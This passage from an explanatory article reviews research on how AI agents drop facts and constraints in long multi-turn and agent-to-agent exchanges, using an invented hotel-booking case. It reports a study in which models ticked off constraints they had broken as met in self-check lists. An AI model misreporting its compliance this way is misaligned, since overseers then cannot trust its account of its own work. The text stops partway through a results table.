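# How long exchanges between AI agents lose facts and constraints

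## How a conversation between two AI agents works

An AI agent is a language model that acts on its own over many steps, sending messages or using tools such as a search engine or a booking system. It usually acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Sometimes it deals with an agent acting for someone else, called its counterpart. For example, a traveller's agent might write to a hotel's agent, or a buyer's agent might haggle with a supplier's.

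Companies are building shared infrastructure for such dealings. The Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol, an open standard that Google first developed, sets out how agents from different firms find each other and exchange messages. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), more than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, and some already used it in supply chains, insurance and financial services. The Foundation hosts the project and so has an interest in promoting it, but the backers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Agents using the protocol can hand each other tasks "without sharing internal memory".

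In long exchanges, agents misstate facts, start treating early guesses as established, and stop following limits that a principal set. Much of this follows from how a language model takes part in a conversation.

### What a model reads before it writes

A language model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same while people use it, so anything specific to a conversation has to reach it as text. A model's context is all the text it receives when it writes its next message. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise tells developers to send its Claude models the full history every time. An agent that writes ten messages therefore processes its transcript ten times, and the transcript is longer each time.

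OpenAI and Anthropic can also store the transcript on their own servers, but this changes little besides where the text is kept. OpenAI still counts and bills all the earlier text as input to each new request. In Anthropic's version, which is in beta, a conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

The model has no memory separate from the transcript to check it against. Anthropic even lets developers write earlier replies for the model, which then continues from them. So if a wrong price enters the transcript at message four, it is still there at message fourteen, with the same status as the correct prices.

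A typical context opens with system instructions, standing text from a developer or business that sets out the agent's role and rules. The messages so far and the results of any tools the agent has used come next. Developers can also add system instructions later, and on recent Claude models these carry the same authority as the ones at the top. All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read and write in one request. When a conversation is about to outgrow the window, the software around the model often replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. The model then works from the summary.

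### Two agents, two transcripts

A conversation between two agents produces two different transcripts. Each agent's transcript starts with its own system instructions and includes the results of its own tool calls. Only the messages the agents send each other appear in both. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup in its experiments, with the buyer's budget and the seller's price list both private. A turn is one message by one party, together with any tool use that led to it. In these experiments, an agent could call its model up to ten times to check stock or prices before replying.

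Keeping the two agents' transcripts separate makes commercial sense, since a buyer does not want the seller to see its budget. It also means that neither agent can see how the other interpreted a message. If compaction shortens one transcript, the other may stay unchanged, and nothing in the exchange alerts either agent to the difference.

Each agent also has to keep track of whose wishes count. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, covers negotiations in which Claude acts for one person and another AI agent acts for someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests, and it need not follow the other agent's instructions. But in an agent's context, the words of the party it represents and those of the other agent are both text, often on the same subject and in a similar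 tone, and the other agent's are usually more recent.

### Ana's hotel room

What follows is an invented example. Ana asks an agent to book her a hotel room and gives it four constraints, that is, requirements that hold until she lifts them:

- the room costs at most 180 euros a night;
- the booking is refundable;
- the hotel has step-free access;
- she can arrive after 22:00.

Ana's agent writes to the hotel's agent, whose system instructions are to fill rooms at a good price. The two exchange about two dozen messages about dates, beds, breakfast and a loyalty scheme. Ana ends up with a booking that breaks all four constraints, each in a different way.

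Ana's agent asked about access, the hotel's agent replied that the building had a lift, and Ana's agent wrote back that this was perfect. Ana's agent never asked about the entrance. It assumed the entrance was step-free because that was the most likely answer, but three steps lead from the street to the lobby.

The refundable booking differs because no information was missing. Ana's agent accepted the hotel agent's offer of a cheaper, nonrefundable rate even though her exact request was still in its context.

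The conversation had grown long, so the software had compacted it into a summary. Ana had written "at most 180 euros a night", but this became "budget around 180 euros" in the summary. When the hotel's agent proposed 189 euros, Ana's agent accepted, which was reasonable given the summary.

Ana's agent correctly told the hotel's agent that she would arrive after 22:00. The hotel's agent then left a note for the agent that runs the front desk, but wrote "by 22:00" instead of "after 22:00". At 22:00 the front desk gave her room away.

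The way to tell these losses apart is to check what was in the agent's context when it made the wrong move. The fact about the steps was never there. The word "refundable" was there. The strict price limit had been there until a summary replaced it, and the arrival time was already wrong when it came in. The remedies therefore differ. A larger context window might have saved the price limit by delaying compaction, but it would not have supplied the fact about the steps. Repeating Ana's wishes to her own agent might have saved the refund, but the front desk would still have worked from the wrong note.

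Real sessions between people and programming agents give a rough idea of how common two of these losses are. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 such sessions where a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. In 27%, it had acted on a wrong reading of the request, and in 44% of those, the developer had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with something plausible. One agent, for instance, took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. The 44% is less precise than it looks, because a language model sorted the episodes and its labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time. The count also excludes mistakes that no developer complained about.

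### Grounding

People lose facts in conversation too, and they have habits for catching the loss early. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the classic account of these habits. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know that they share. What one person says becomes part of it only once both people believe the listener has understood. Grounding is the work they do together to reach that belief. Understanding need only be "sufficient for current purposes", so the standard is higher when more is at stake.

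Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker puts forward an utterance, and in the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yes, and only then does she answer no. On their analysis, he had not managed to ask his question until she had checked its ending with him. Listeners usually give evidence with less effort, by saying "uh huh", nodding, taking a next turn that fits what came before, or continuing to pay attention.

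People check exact details more strictly than other content. British callers to directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back word for word more than 70% of the time. Clark and Brennan also reprint a call in which a customer gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the other speaker says "forty-one", and the customer immediately corrects the digit. If the front desk's agent had repeated the arrival time, Ana's agent could have corrected any mistake about "by 22:00" in the same way.

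Repetition would not have helped with the lift, because both agents could have written "lift" ten times and still meant different things by it. Clark and Brennan describe another technique that suits this case, in which one side offers an alternative description and waits for the other to confirm it. Ana's agent could have asked whether a guest can get from the pavement to the bed without climbing any steps.

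Grounding also depends on the medium. Face to face, a listener can nod with almost no effort while the speaker is still talking. An exchange between agents is closer to email, one of the media Clark and Brennan compare. Both sides can reread old messages and revise new ones before sending them, but neither can see whether the other is paying attention, and each has to send a message to confirm that it has understood. Clark and Brennan expect people to check less when checking takes more effort, which is risky because faults "tend to snowball". This explains human habits better than it explains agents, which can send another short message with little effort.

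Even between people, grounding can confirm a mistake. People readily take silence for agreement, and an apparent acceptance may hide a misunderstanding, according to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026). The "perfect" after the lift is this kind of acceptance.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) argues that what counts as established depends on how the other party took up a turn as well as on the words in the record, so the transcript is not the same as the common ground. A summary can misstate what was established. For example, if the hotel's agent wrote that it would look into a late arrival, a summary might shorten this to "late arrival arranged" and lose the fact that nobody had agreed to anything. Most research on grounding has not dealt with this case. According to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What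 We Established* (2026), earlier studies looked at single conversations short enough for the model to have the whole history available.

### What a person adds

When a person talks with an AI, the person does most of the checking. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of people talking to chatbots with dialogues in which a human played the assistant. Chatbot users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for users with a human assistant. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, a third of their users' rate, and acknowledged requests so freely that an acknowledgement was poor evidence of understanding.

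The human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so they do not seem to have asked more often, but their users had much less to correct. The tasks in the two sets also differed, so the comparison is loose. Misunderstandings tended to follow one another. The chance that a turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% when the previous turn had signalled one.

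Those logs come from older models, but people still often correct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with programming agents up to September 2026. Developers interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in half of all turns, while the agents rarely stopped to ask a question. Most sessions still went well, and a language model that rated their success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100. The developers had chosen to share their logs and many knew exactly what they wanted, so other users may well catch fewer mistakes.

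Much of what people contribute is repetition. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), 10 of 16 users reported that the agent lost context and gradually drifted from the original goal. They coped by breaking tasks into smaller steps, putting more detail into the first request, or explaining everything again, sometimes in a new chat. Restatement means giving the goal or the constraints again in full. It puts Ana's 180 euros back into the context as she wrote it, even if a summary has since changed or dropped it.

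Two agents talking to each other have no such person. Shekkizhar and colleagues see this as the main difference, because a human partner continually steers an agent, often without noticing, while two agents have only the instructions they started with.

Talking does help agents coordinate. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents divided a limited stock of resources between their private projects. Each model could solve the puzzles alone when it had all the information. Where the two agents' goals conflicted most, pairs found the best joint division in 7.5% of rounds without messages and in 33% with them. If a pair asked for more than the stock held, both agents scored zero, and pairs earned points again in 83% of the rounds that followed such a failure. The score provided some of the correction that a person would otherwise provide. Ana's agent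 gets no score, so its booking goes through and she discovers the mistake about the entrance when she reaches the steps.

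## Early guesses that the model keeps building on

Ana's agent guessed that the hotel's entrance was step-free and never revisited the guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models do when they have to reply before they have all the information. Most later research starts from this experiment, and ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named the study one of its outstanding papers. The models tested are now old, but other researchers have repeated the experiment on newer ones.

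### One instruction in pieces

The experiment uses tasks that models usually get right from a complete instruction, and gives them the same instruction a piece at a time. One task is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay, who is making snowballs. Laban and colleagues call the pieces shards and cut this problem into five:

- the user wants to know how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight;
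- the fight is with his sister;
- he makes 20 snowballs an hour;
- he needs 60;
- 2 of them melt every 15 minutes.

The answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only twelve an hour. But a model that has seen only the first four pieces can work out an answer of three hours, with no sign that a piece is missing. When it learns about the melting, it has to drop that answer and start again. If it adjusts the old answer instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and get 4.2 hours.

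GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user in these conversations. It has all the pieces, and for each message it picks the one that best fits the conversation and rewords it lightly. The model under test is not told that more information is coming. It can ask a question, discuss the problem, offer several possible answers or commit to one. If it commits, software marks the answer. A correct answer ends the conversation. After a wrong one, the user just sends the next piece, until none are left.

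The scoring is generous to models that receive an instruction in pieces, because a conversation gets the score of its best answer (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version). A model that receives five pieces therefore has up to five tries, compared with one for a model that receives the complete instruction.

The main comparison is between three conditions:

- FULL: the user sends the original instruction in one message.
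- CONCAT: the user sends all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- SHARDED: the user sends one piece per message.

CONCAT tests whether the rewording lowers scores. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the drop comes from spreading the information out. Laban and colleagues kept only instructions for which the CONCAT score was at least 80% of the FULL score in trial runs, and they reviewed every set of pieces by hand. In two more conditions, RECAP and SNOWBALL, the user also repeated earlier pieces, which recovered part of the loss.

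The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, choosing calls to software tools ("Actions"), solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions, and each model attempted each instruction ten times per condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. In a sample the researchers read, mistakes by the simulated user or the marking software had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of conversations.

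### Average, aptitude and unreliability

A model writes something slightly different each time, so ten runs of one instruction give ten scores. Each score S runs from 0 to 100, and for code, database queries, tool calls and maths it is either 0 or 100. From the N scores for an instruction, Laban and colleagues calculate three numbers:

- average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
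- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Both numbers are then averaged over all the instructions.

Suppose a model's average score on ten instructions falls from 90 to 60. It might now solve six of them every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might still solve nine of them, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. Retrying often works in the second case but never in the first.

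### What the fifteen models lost

Models scored on average 39% lower in SHARDED than in FULL, and almost every model did worse on every task. In CONCAT they kept 95% of the FULL score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst SHARDED runs of the same instruction were 50 points apart on average. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models became much less reliable and only slightly less able. Their metrics exaggerate this contrast. On a task with only right and wrong answers, two successes in ten runs give an aptitude of 100. A model that went from always succeeding to succeeding half the time would therefore keep a perfect aptitude, while its unreliability would rise from 0 to 100. Still, the result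 shows that the models could often solve the task from the scattered pieces, but not consistently.

Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word, did not fix this. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 in FULL but stayed around 30 in SHARDED. Outputs still vary a little at that setting, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change everything that follows.

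Laban and colleagues also describe the loss as a 25-point drop, from 90% to 65%, which is 28% of the starting score. They get the 39% by calculating what share of its FULL score each model lost on each task, and averaging those shares. This gives a lot of weight to tasks with low scores. GPT-4.1's score for summaries fell by only 13 points, from 26.5 to 13.3, but that was half of its starting score. Its score for Python fell by 24 points, from 96.6 to 72.6, which was a quarter. The 90% cannot be an average over all six tasks, since no model scored above 55 on captions or 32 on summaries even with the complete instruction.

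The loss appears as soon as the user spreads an instruction over two messages. Laban and colleagues divided each of 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable at two pieces, and dividing the instructions further made little difference.

The exception was translation from German to English, where neither model did noticeably worse when the user sent the document two sentences at a time instead of all at once. A new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues therefore expect losses in tasks where a late detail can invalidate work the model has already done.

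### How an early answer does damage

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for causes and found four patterns.

Models answer too early. On code and maths, conversations scored 31 on average when the model first gave an answer in the opening fifth and 64 when it waited until the last fifth, even though a model that waits gets fewer tries. On the other four tasks, the models nearly always answered the first message, so early and late answers couldn't be compared.

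Models also keep building on their wrong answers. In most of the tasks where length could be compared, each new attempt was longer than the one before, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a complete instruction. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, which suggests that they contained code for requirements the model had made up. In one maths conversation, the user wanted a total number of calories. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, began by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It adjusted them as real details arrived, and finally gave the calories for one kind of muffin instead of the total.

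Details from the middle of the conversation get less attention. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents with each message. After the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to the newest documents and 8% were to those from the second or third message. Documents from the first message were also cited more often than those from the middle.

Finally, on five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. The exception was tool calls, where conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest. Laban and colleagues think a long reply contains more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for.

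All of this evidence is correlational. A difficult instruction might cause both long replies and wrong answers, and a model might wait to answer only when something is obviously missing.

### Replacing the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether models fail because they build on their own guesses. They took finished SHARDED conversations by five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write the final answer again. If the guesses cause the failures, the new answers should be better.

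Deleting the model's replies raised the average score only slightly, from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of .027 over 2,973 conversations. The gap between FULL and SHARDED in the same study averaged about .19, so the deletion closed roughly a seventh of it.

The small average combines large gains and losses. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores for tool calls rose by .223 while scores for code fell by .133, perhaps because an imperfect draft is more useful for writing code than no draft. DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse without its own replies, while the other four models did better.

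The replacement also made the conversations shorter, which might have helped by itself. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. On the 264 conversations where they could compare the two, the gain was .068 with the long filler and .069 with the short one, so the improvement came from removing the content of the earlier replies.

They then took 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements changed nothing, and about one in ten made the result worse. The replies that had hurt the result could be almost anywhere in the conversation, so a rule such as "forget the oldest messages" would not find them.

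The 63.7% probably overestimates how often a bad reply caused the failure. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, which gave the model that many new chances at a task it had just failed, and some would have succeeded by luck. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. They also kept the user's messages fixed, although a real user might have responded differently to a different reply.

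*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) had similar results. It compared full transcripts with ones that left out most or all of the model's past replies, and quality often stayed about the same. The paper uses the term "context pollution" for errors and habits of style that spread from one reply to the next. The two studies support Laban and colleagues' claim that a model's early answers can ruin its later ones, but they do not support treating this as the main reason for the average loss, most of which remains when the early answers are removed.

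### Is the request the problem?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They argue that guessing early is sensible for a model because its training rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. But people express themselves in fragments, and a model can read a fragment as approval of its guess when the user meant it as a correction. The simulated user makes this worse because it never says that an answer is wrong.

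They put the argument in a formula. Let C be the conversation so far, I something the user might want, and R the reply:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over every possible I

P(I | C) is the probability that the model, given the conversation C, takes I to be what the user wants, and P(R | I) is the probability that it then gives reply R. Liu and colleagues argue that a model stays equally good at carrying out a clear request, so the loss must come from misjudging what the user wants. When the conversation leaves this open, the model assumes the user means what an average user would. They conclude that larger models and better training alone cannot solve the problem.

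As evidence, Liu and colleagues state that every model in Laban and colleagues' table lost about 60% of its score, regardless of model size. They misread the table, which lists the share of the FULL score that each model kept. The shares range from 50.5% to 66.1% and average 61%, so the average loss was 39%. The losses in Liu and colleagues' own runs were also below 60%, at 38% for GPT-4o-mini, 36% for a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2, and 47% for GPT-5.2. They are right that the models in the table lost fairly similar shares.

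The formula also fits the beginning of a conversation better than the end. After the first message about Jay, the model cannot know what is coming. By the last message it has every piece, and the CONCAT results show that the same pieces in one message are nearly always enough. At that point, the model misjudges how the pieces fit together and which parts of the transcript still apply.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice. The model doing the task sees only that request. Another model writes a short list of rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, five per task.

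| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

These scores are averages over code, database queries, tool calls and maths. The 91.1 for GPT-5.2 is the average of its four task scores, although Liu and colleagues print 92.7. The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for each model. It worked much better than Mem0, a system that stores facts from a conversation and looks them up later. Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and a plain summary raised it to 54.7, so forgetting what the user had said was evidently not the main problem.

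But the mediator's success does not show that Liu and colleagues are right about the cause. One of its rules is to take details only from the user and ignore what the AI wrote, which removes the model's early guesses, as Li and colleagues did. It also puts the user's information into one message, as CONCAT does. Laban and colleagues would expect both changes to help.

Later results count against the claim that training cannot solve the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a model to hold back while information is missing, then to answer as if it had received the complete instruction at once. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in the SHARDED condition from 44.7% to 71.7%. Llama's own answers to complete instructions served as the examples of correct answers, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples of holding back. When Llama wrote both, accuracy still reached 70.1%.

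Nobody in this debate tested a user who objects to wrong answers, though the real programmers in Baumann and colleagues' logs often did object. Liu and colleagues' account implies that such a user would lose less than the simulated one. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than theirs, because real users may never supply everything the model needs. Both predictions could be true, but of different conversations.

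### Newer models

The 2025 scores are history, but the loss is not. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave 414 of the original tasks to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% with the complete task in one message and 55.4% when the user revealed it gradually. They scored only the final reply, which is stricter than counting the best one. The average hides large differences between tasks, as the results for two of the models show (accuracy in percent):

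| Task | Luna, one message | Luna, gradual | Sonnet 5, one message | Sonnet 5, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96 | 93 | 97 | 88 |
| Maths | 95 | 77 | 95 | 65 |
| Database queries | 94 | 43 | 94 | 42 |
| Tool calls | 87 | 41 | 95 | 51 |

On code, the best models have nearly closed the gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reason may be recent work on programming agents, which have long exchanges with users. The database results look odd because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% in the gradual condition, though they differ greatly in strength. This suggests that something in the test itself, perhaps how it divides the queries, limits what any model can achieve. If so, the average overstates how badly these models handle conversation.

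Chen and colleagues also let the user propose a change and then withdraw it. In their example, a customer buying four bags suggests two instead, then decides against it, so the price should stay at $300. Withdrawn proposals cut accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4%, and the wrong answers often contained the rejected detail. Asking two questions about a requirement without changing it cut accuracy only to 51.0%. Part of the loss doesn't depend on the number of messages, since accuracy still fell from 91.7% to 84.2% when the user put the complete task, the proposal and its withdrawal into a single message. Training models to answer the full dialogue as they would answer a clear statement of the user's final request raised accuracy by about 11 points.

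Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, studied users who change what they want. They took a task with a known answer, made it the last request in a conversation, and invented a plausible history leading up to it. In that history, the user can reveal a new detail, revise an earlier one, or switch from a related task. After six such changes, two of each kind, GPT 5.5's score on the same kind of school maths fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. It scored 96.0% with only two reveals, 97.0% with only two revisions, and 87.5% with only two switches.

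Learning a couple of details late does little harm to a strong recent model's performance on easy maths. Performance drops more when the model has to work out which parts of a previous task still apply. Tack and colleagues also asked the older GPT 5.1 after each message what the user now wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 82% after two switches, which gives some support to Liu and colleagues' view that models misjudge the request. But when the user restated the current request in full every time, GPT 5.5 still did worse on database queries than with a single message, so misjudging the request is not the whole problem.

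Results on tasks with many steps were mixed. On a set of real programming problems, GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80% after the six changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero because it used up its allowance of tool calls before finishing, mostly on searching through files, rather than because it built a wrong answer on a guess. In web search, two reveals alone took GPT 5.5 from 65% to 46%, so the maths results may not generalise to other tasks.

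In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models answered questions using document search. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the clues arrived one at a time. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude barely changed. This is the same pattern as in 2025, though milder.

The comparison of FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED shows that some of this loss comes from rewording the question rather than from conversation. With a simple keyword search, turning the question into a list of clues lowered the score by 11.7 points out of 100, because the search found different documents. Sending the clues one at a time recovered 5.2 of those points, since each message triggered a new search. But even when both versions had found all the necessary documents, the gradual version scored 11.6 points lower because the models failed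 to combine the evidence.

Handa and Azad also found that stronger models were not always more robust. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best scores overall but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost 0.7. In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, Luna had the smallest gap of the five models, at .137, and the weakest model had the largest, at .224. Both results suggest that the share lost varies by model.

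Performance drops less with ordinary follow-up requests. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested tool-using agents on a request and two follow-ups that depended on it. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 74.7% of the opening requests and 68.6% of the second follow-ups, with most of the drop at the first follow-up. Some of the drop may come from the grading, because the model that judged the answers could not see earlier tool results and so could not always tell where a fact came from.

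### A counterpart that does not correct mistakes

Laban and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all used a simulated user who knows the whole task, so applying their results to two agents acting for different people is an inference. Liu and colleagues treat the simulated user's silence about wrong answers as a flaw of the test, but many real counterparts would be silent too. The hotel's agent does not know that Ana cannot manage steps, so when Ana's agent answers "perfect" to the news about the lift, the reply doesn't look like a mistake. An agent whose job is to fill rooms also has little reason to look for one.

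The simulation is easier than a real negotiation because the user eventually reveals everything. The hotel's agent may never mention the steps, so an agent that guesses early and waits for the facts to correct it could still be waiting when the booking is final. The simulation is also harder in one way, because Ana's agent has all four of her constraints from the start, as in the FULL condition, and only the facts about the hotel arrive in pieces.

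The rejected proposals in Chen and colleagues' study may matter more to agents than the gradual reveals do, because haggling consists largely of offers that one side turns down. If the hotel's agent suggests a nonrefundable rate and Ana's agent declines it, the offer stays in both transcripts, and either agent might later treat it as agreed. First offers can also pull the final price towards themselves, even when both sides remember correctly what they accepted.

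The remedies would correct the guess for only one of the two agents. A mediator could rewrite the transcript of Ana's agent and leave out its wrong guess about the entrance, but the hotel's agent would still have the "perfect" in its own transcript and could reasonably act on it. Ana's agent would also have to tell the hotel's agent that the question of access is still open.

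## Instructions that are still in the text but no longer followed

Ana's agent accepted a nonrefundable rate while her request for a refundable booking was still in its context. The agent may have failed to find the request among two dozen messages about beds and breakfast. Or it may have been able to repeat the request word for word and still failed to apply it to the offer it was answering. Tests of long conversations suggest that strong models fail to apply a rule more often than they fail to find it.

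### Finding a fact deep in a transcript

In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed agents six charts and screenshots, filled the conversation with messages on other subjects, and asked the same questions about the images at several points. At the start, GPT-5 gave the right answer from the right image for 86% of the answerable questions. After about 80,000 tokens (roughly 60,000 English words), it still got 94.0% of those right. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, kept 73.9% of its correct answers, and five open models kept between none and about half of theirs.

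The agents could also look up stored copies of the images with a tool, so these figures do not measure reading alone. The test is also easier in one way than following an instruction, because a question such as "What is the username in the fitness profile?" specifies what to look for. When the cheaper rate arrives, nobody asks Ana's agent whether she wanted a refundable booking, so the agent has to connect the offer with her request unprompted.

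### Repeating a rule and breaking it

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether models that break a rule can still recall it. They gave seven models a standing rule, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, then continued the conversation on the same subject without mentioning the rule again. Whenever an answer broke the rule, they copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model, in the copy, to state the rule. The models could do so in 70 of 79 cases (88.6%).

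The failures were uncommon, though, and 47 of the 79 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. Some of the 79 may not have involved a broken rule, because an answer also failed if it kept the rule but handled the user's latest request badly.

Zhu and Yuan then ran the other six models for up to 50 turns with rules about numbers, format and logic. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50, the models could state their numerical rules every time but followed them only 79.2% of the time. In all five failures, the model had miscounted something in its own reply, which is a different problem from ignoring a limit. Checking Ana's 180-euro limit takes one comparison and no counting, so these failures probably exaggerate the risk to it.

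Models break constraints they can still restate much more often when someone keeps asking for changes. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models develop a research proposal from a brief with five to eight firm constraints. Over six turns, a simulated researcher asked the model to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add another component. After each of the first five turns, the study asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation, and recall was close to perfect.

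Even so, many final proposals stretched or broke at least one constraint. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share that did so despite correct recall ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The exact share therefore reflects the judge as much as the models. Opus classed about nine in ten of these proposals as stretching a constraint, not breaking it. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each proposal, gave a steadier measure, finding an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

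Length cannot explain this result, because the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. The timing also suggests that the requests were responsible. The share of Gemini Flash-Lite's proposals that departed from the brief jumped from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second, then rose only to 87% by the fifth. It did not jump this way when the user just wrote "Continue."

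The person asking for more had also set the constraints, so a model could reasonably read "add one more component" as permission to exceed the budget. Kruthof accepts that this may explain part of the effect. In a conversation between two agents, the requests for changes come from a counterpart who has no authority over the constraints, so an agent has less reason to read them that way.

The models also reported meeting constraints they had departed from. They were instructed to finish with a checklist of the constraints. Kruthof examined 282 departures by the five commercial models. In 229 of them, the checklist included the constraint the model had departed from. The models marked it as met in 223 cases and never flagged a problem. Asking an agent whether it has kept to its limits is therefore a poor check, and it is better to compare the result with the limits.

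Small models can lose track of which instructions apply. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on constraints that the user sometimes edited or withdrew. At the first turn, the model followed 89% of the constraints then in force, and at the eighth it followed 65%. When told to write out the current constraints before each answer, it listed them correctly 0.3% of the time and followed even fewer than it did without the list.

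### Prohibitions and requirements

Zhu and Yuan found little decline over twelve turns, but *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a steep decline for prohibitions. The study ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each, a user asked the model to help investigate a fault in a web application, and at the second turn the model read a policy file with eight rules about how to write its replies. The file contained three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The user then kept telling the model to continue and, at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, asked for a detailed summary of the incident, which software checked against all eight rules.

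The study's headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. These figures describe one model, Mistral Large 3, and the 73% and 33% describe one rule, the ban on bullet points. The model's results for all eight rules give a fuller picture (percentage of 30 conversations in which it followed the rule):

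| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| Never use code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| Never use headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Never use the first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Never use the word "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |
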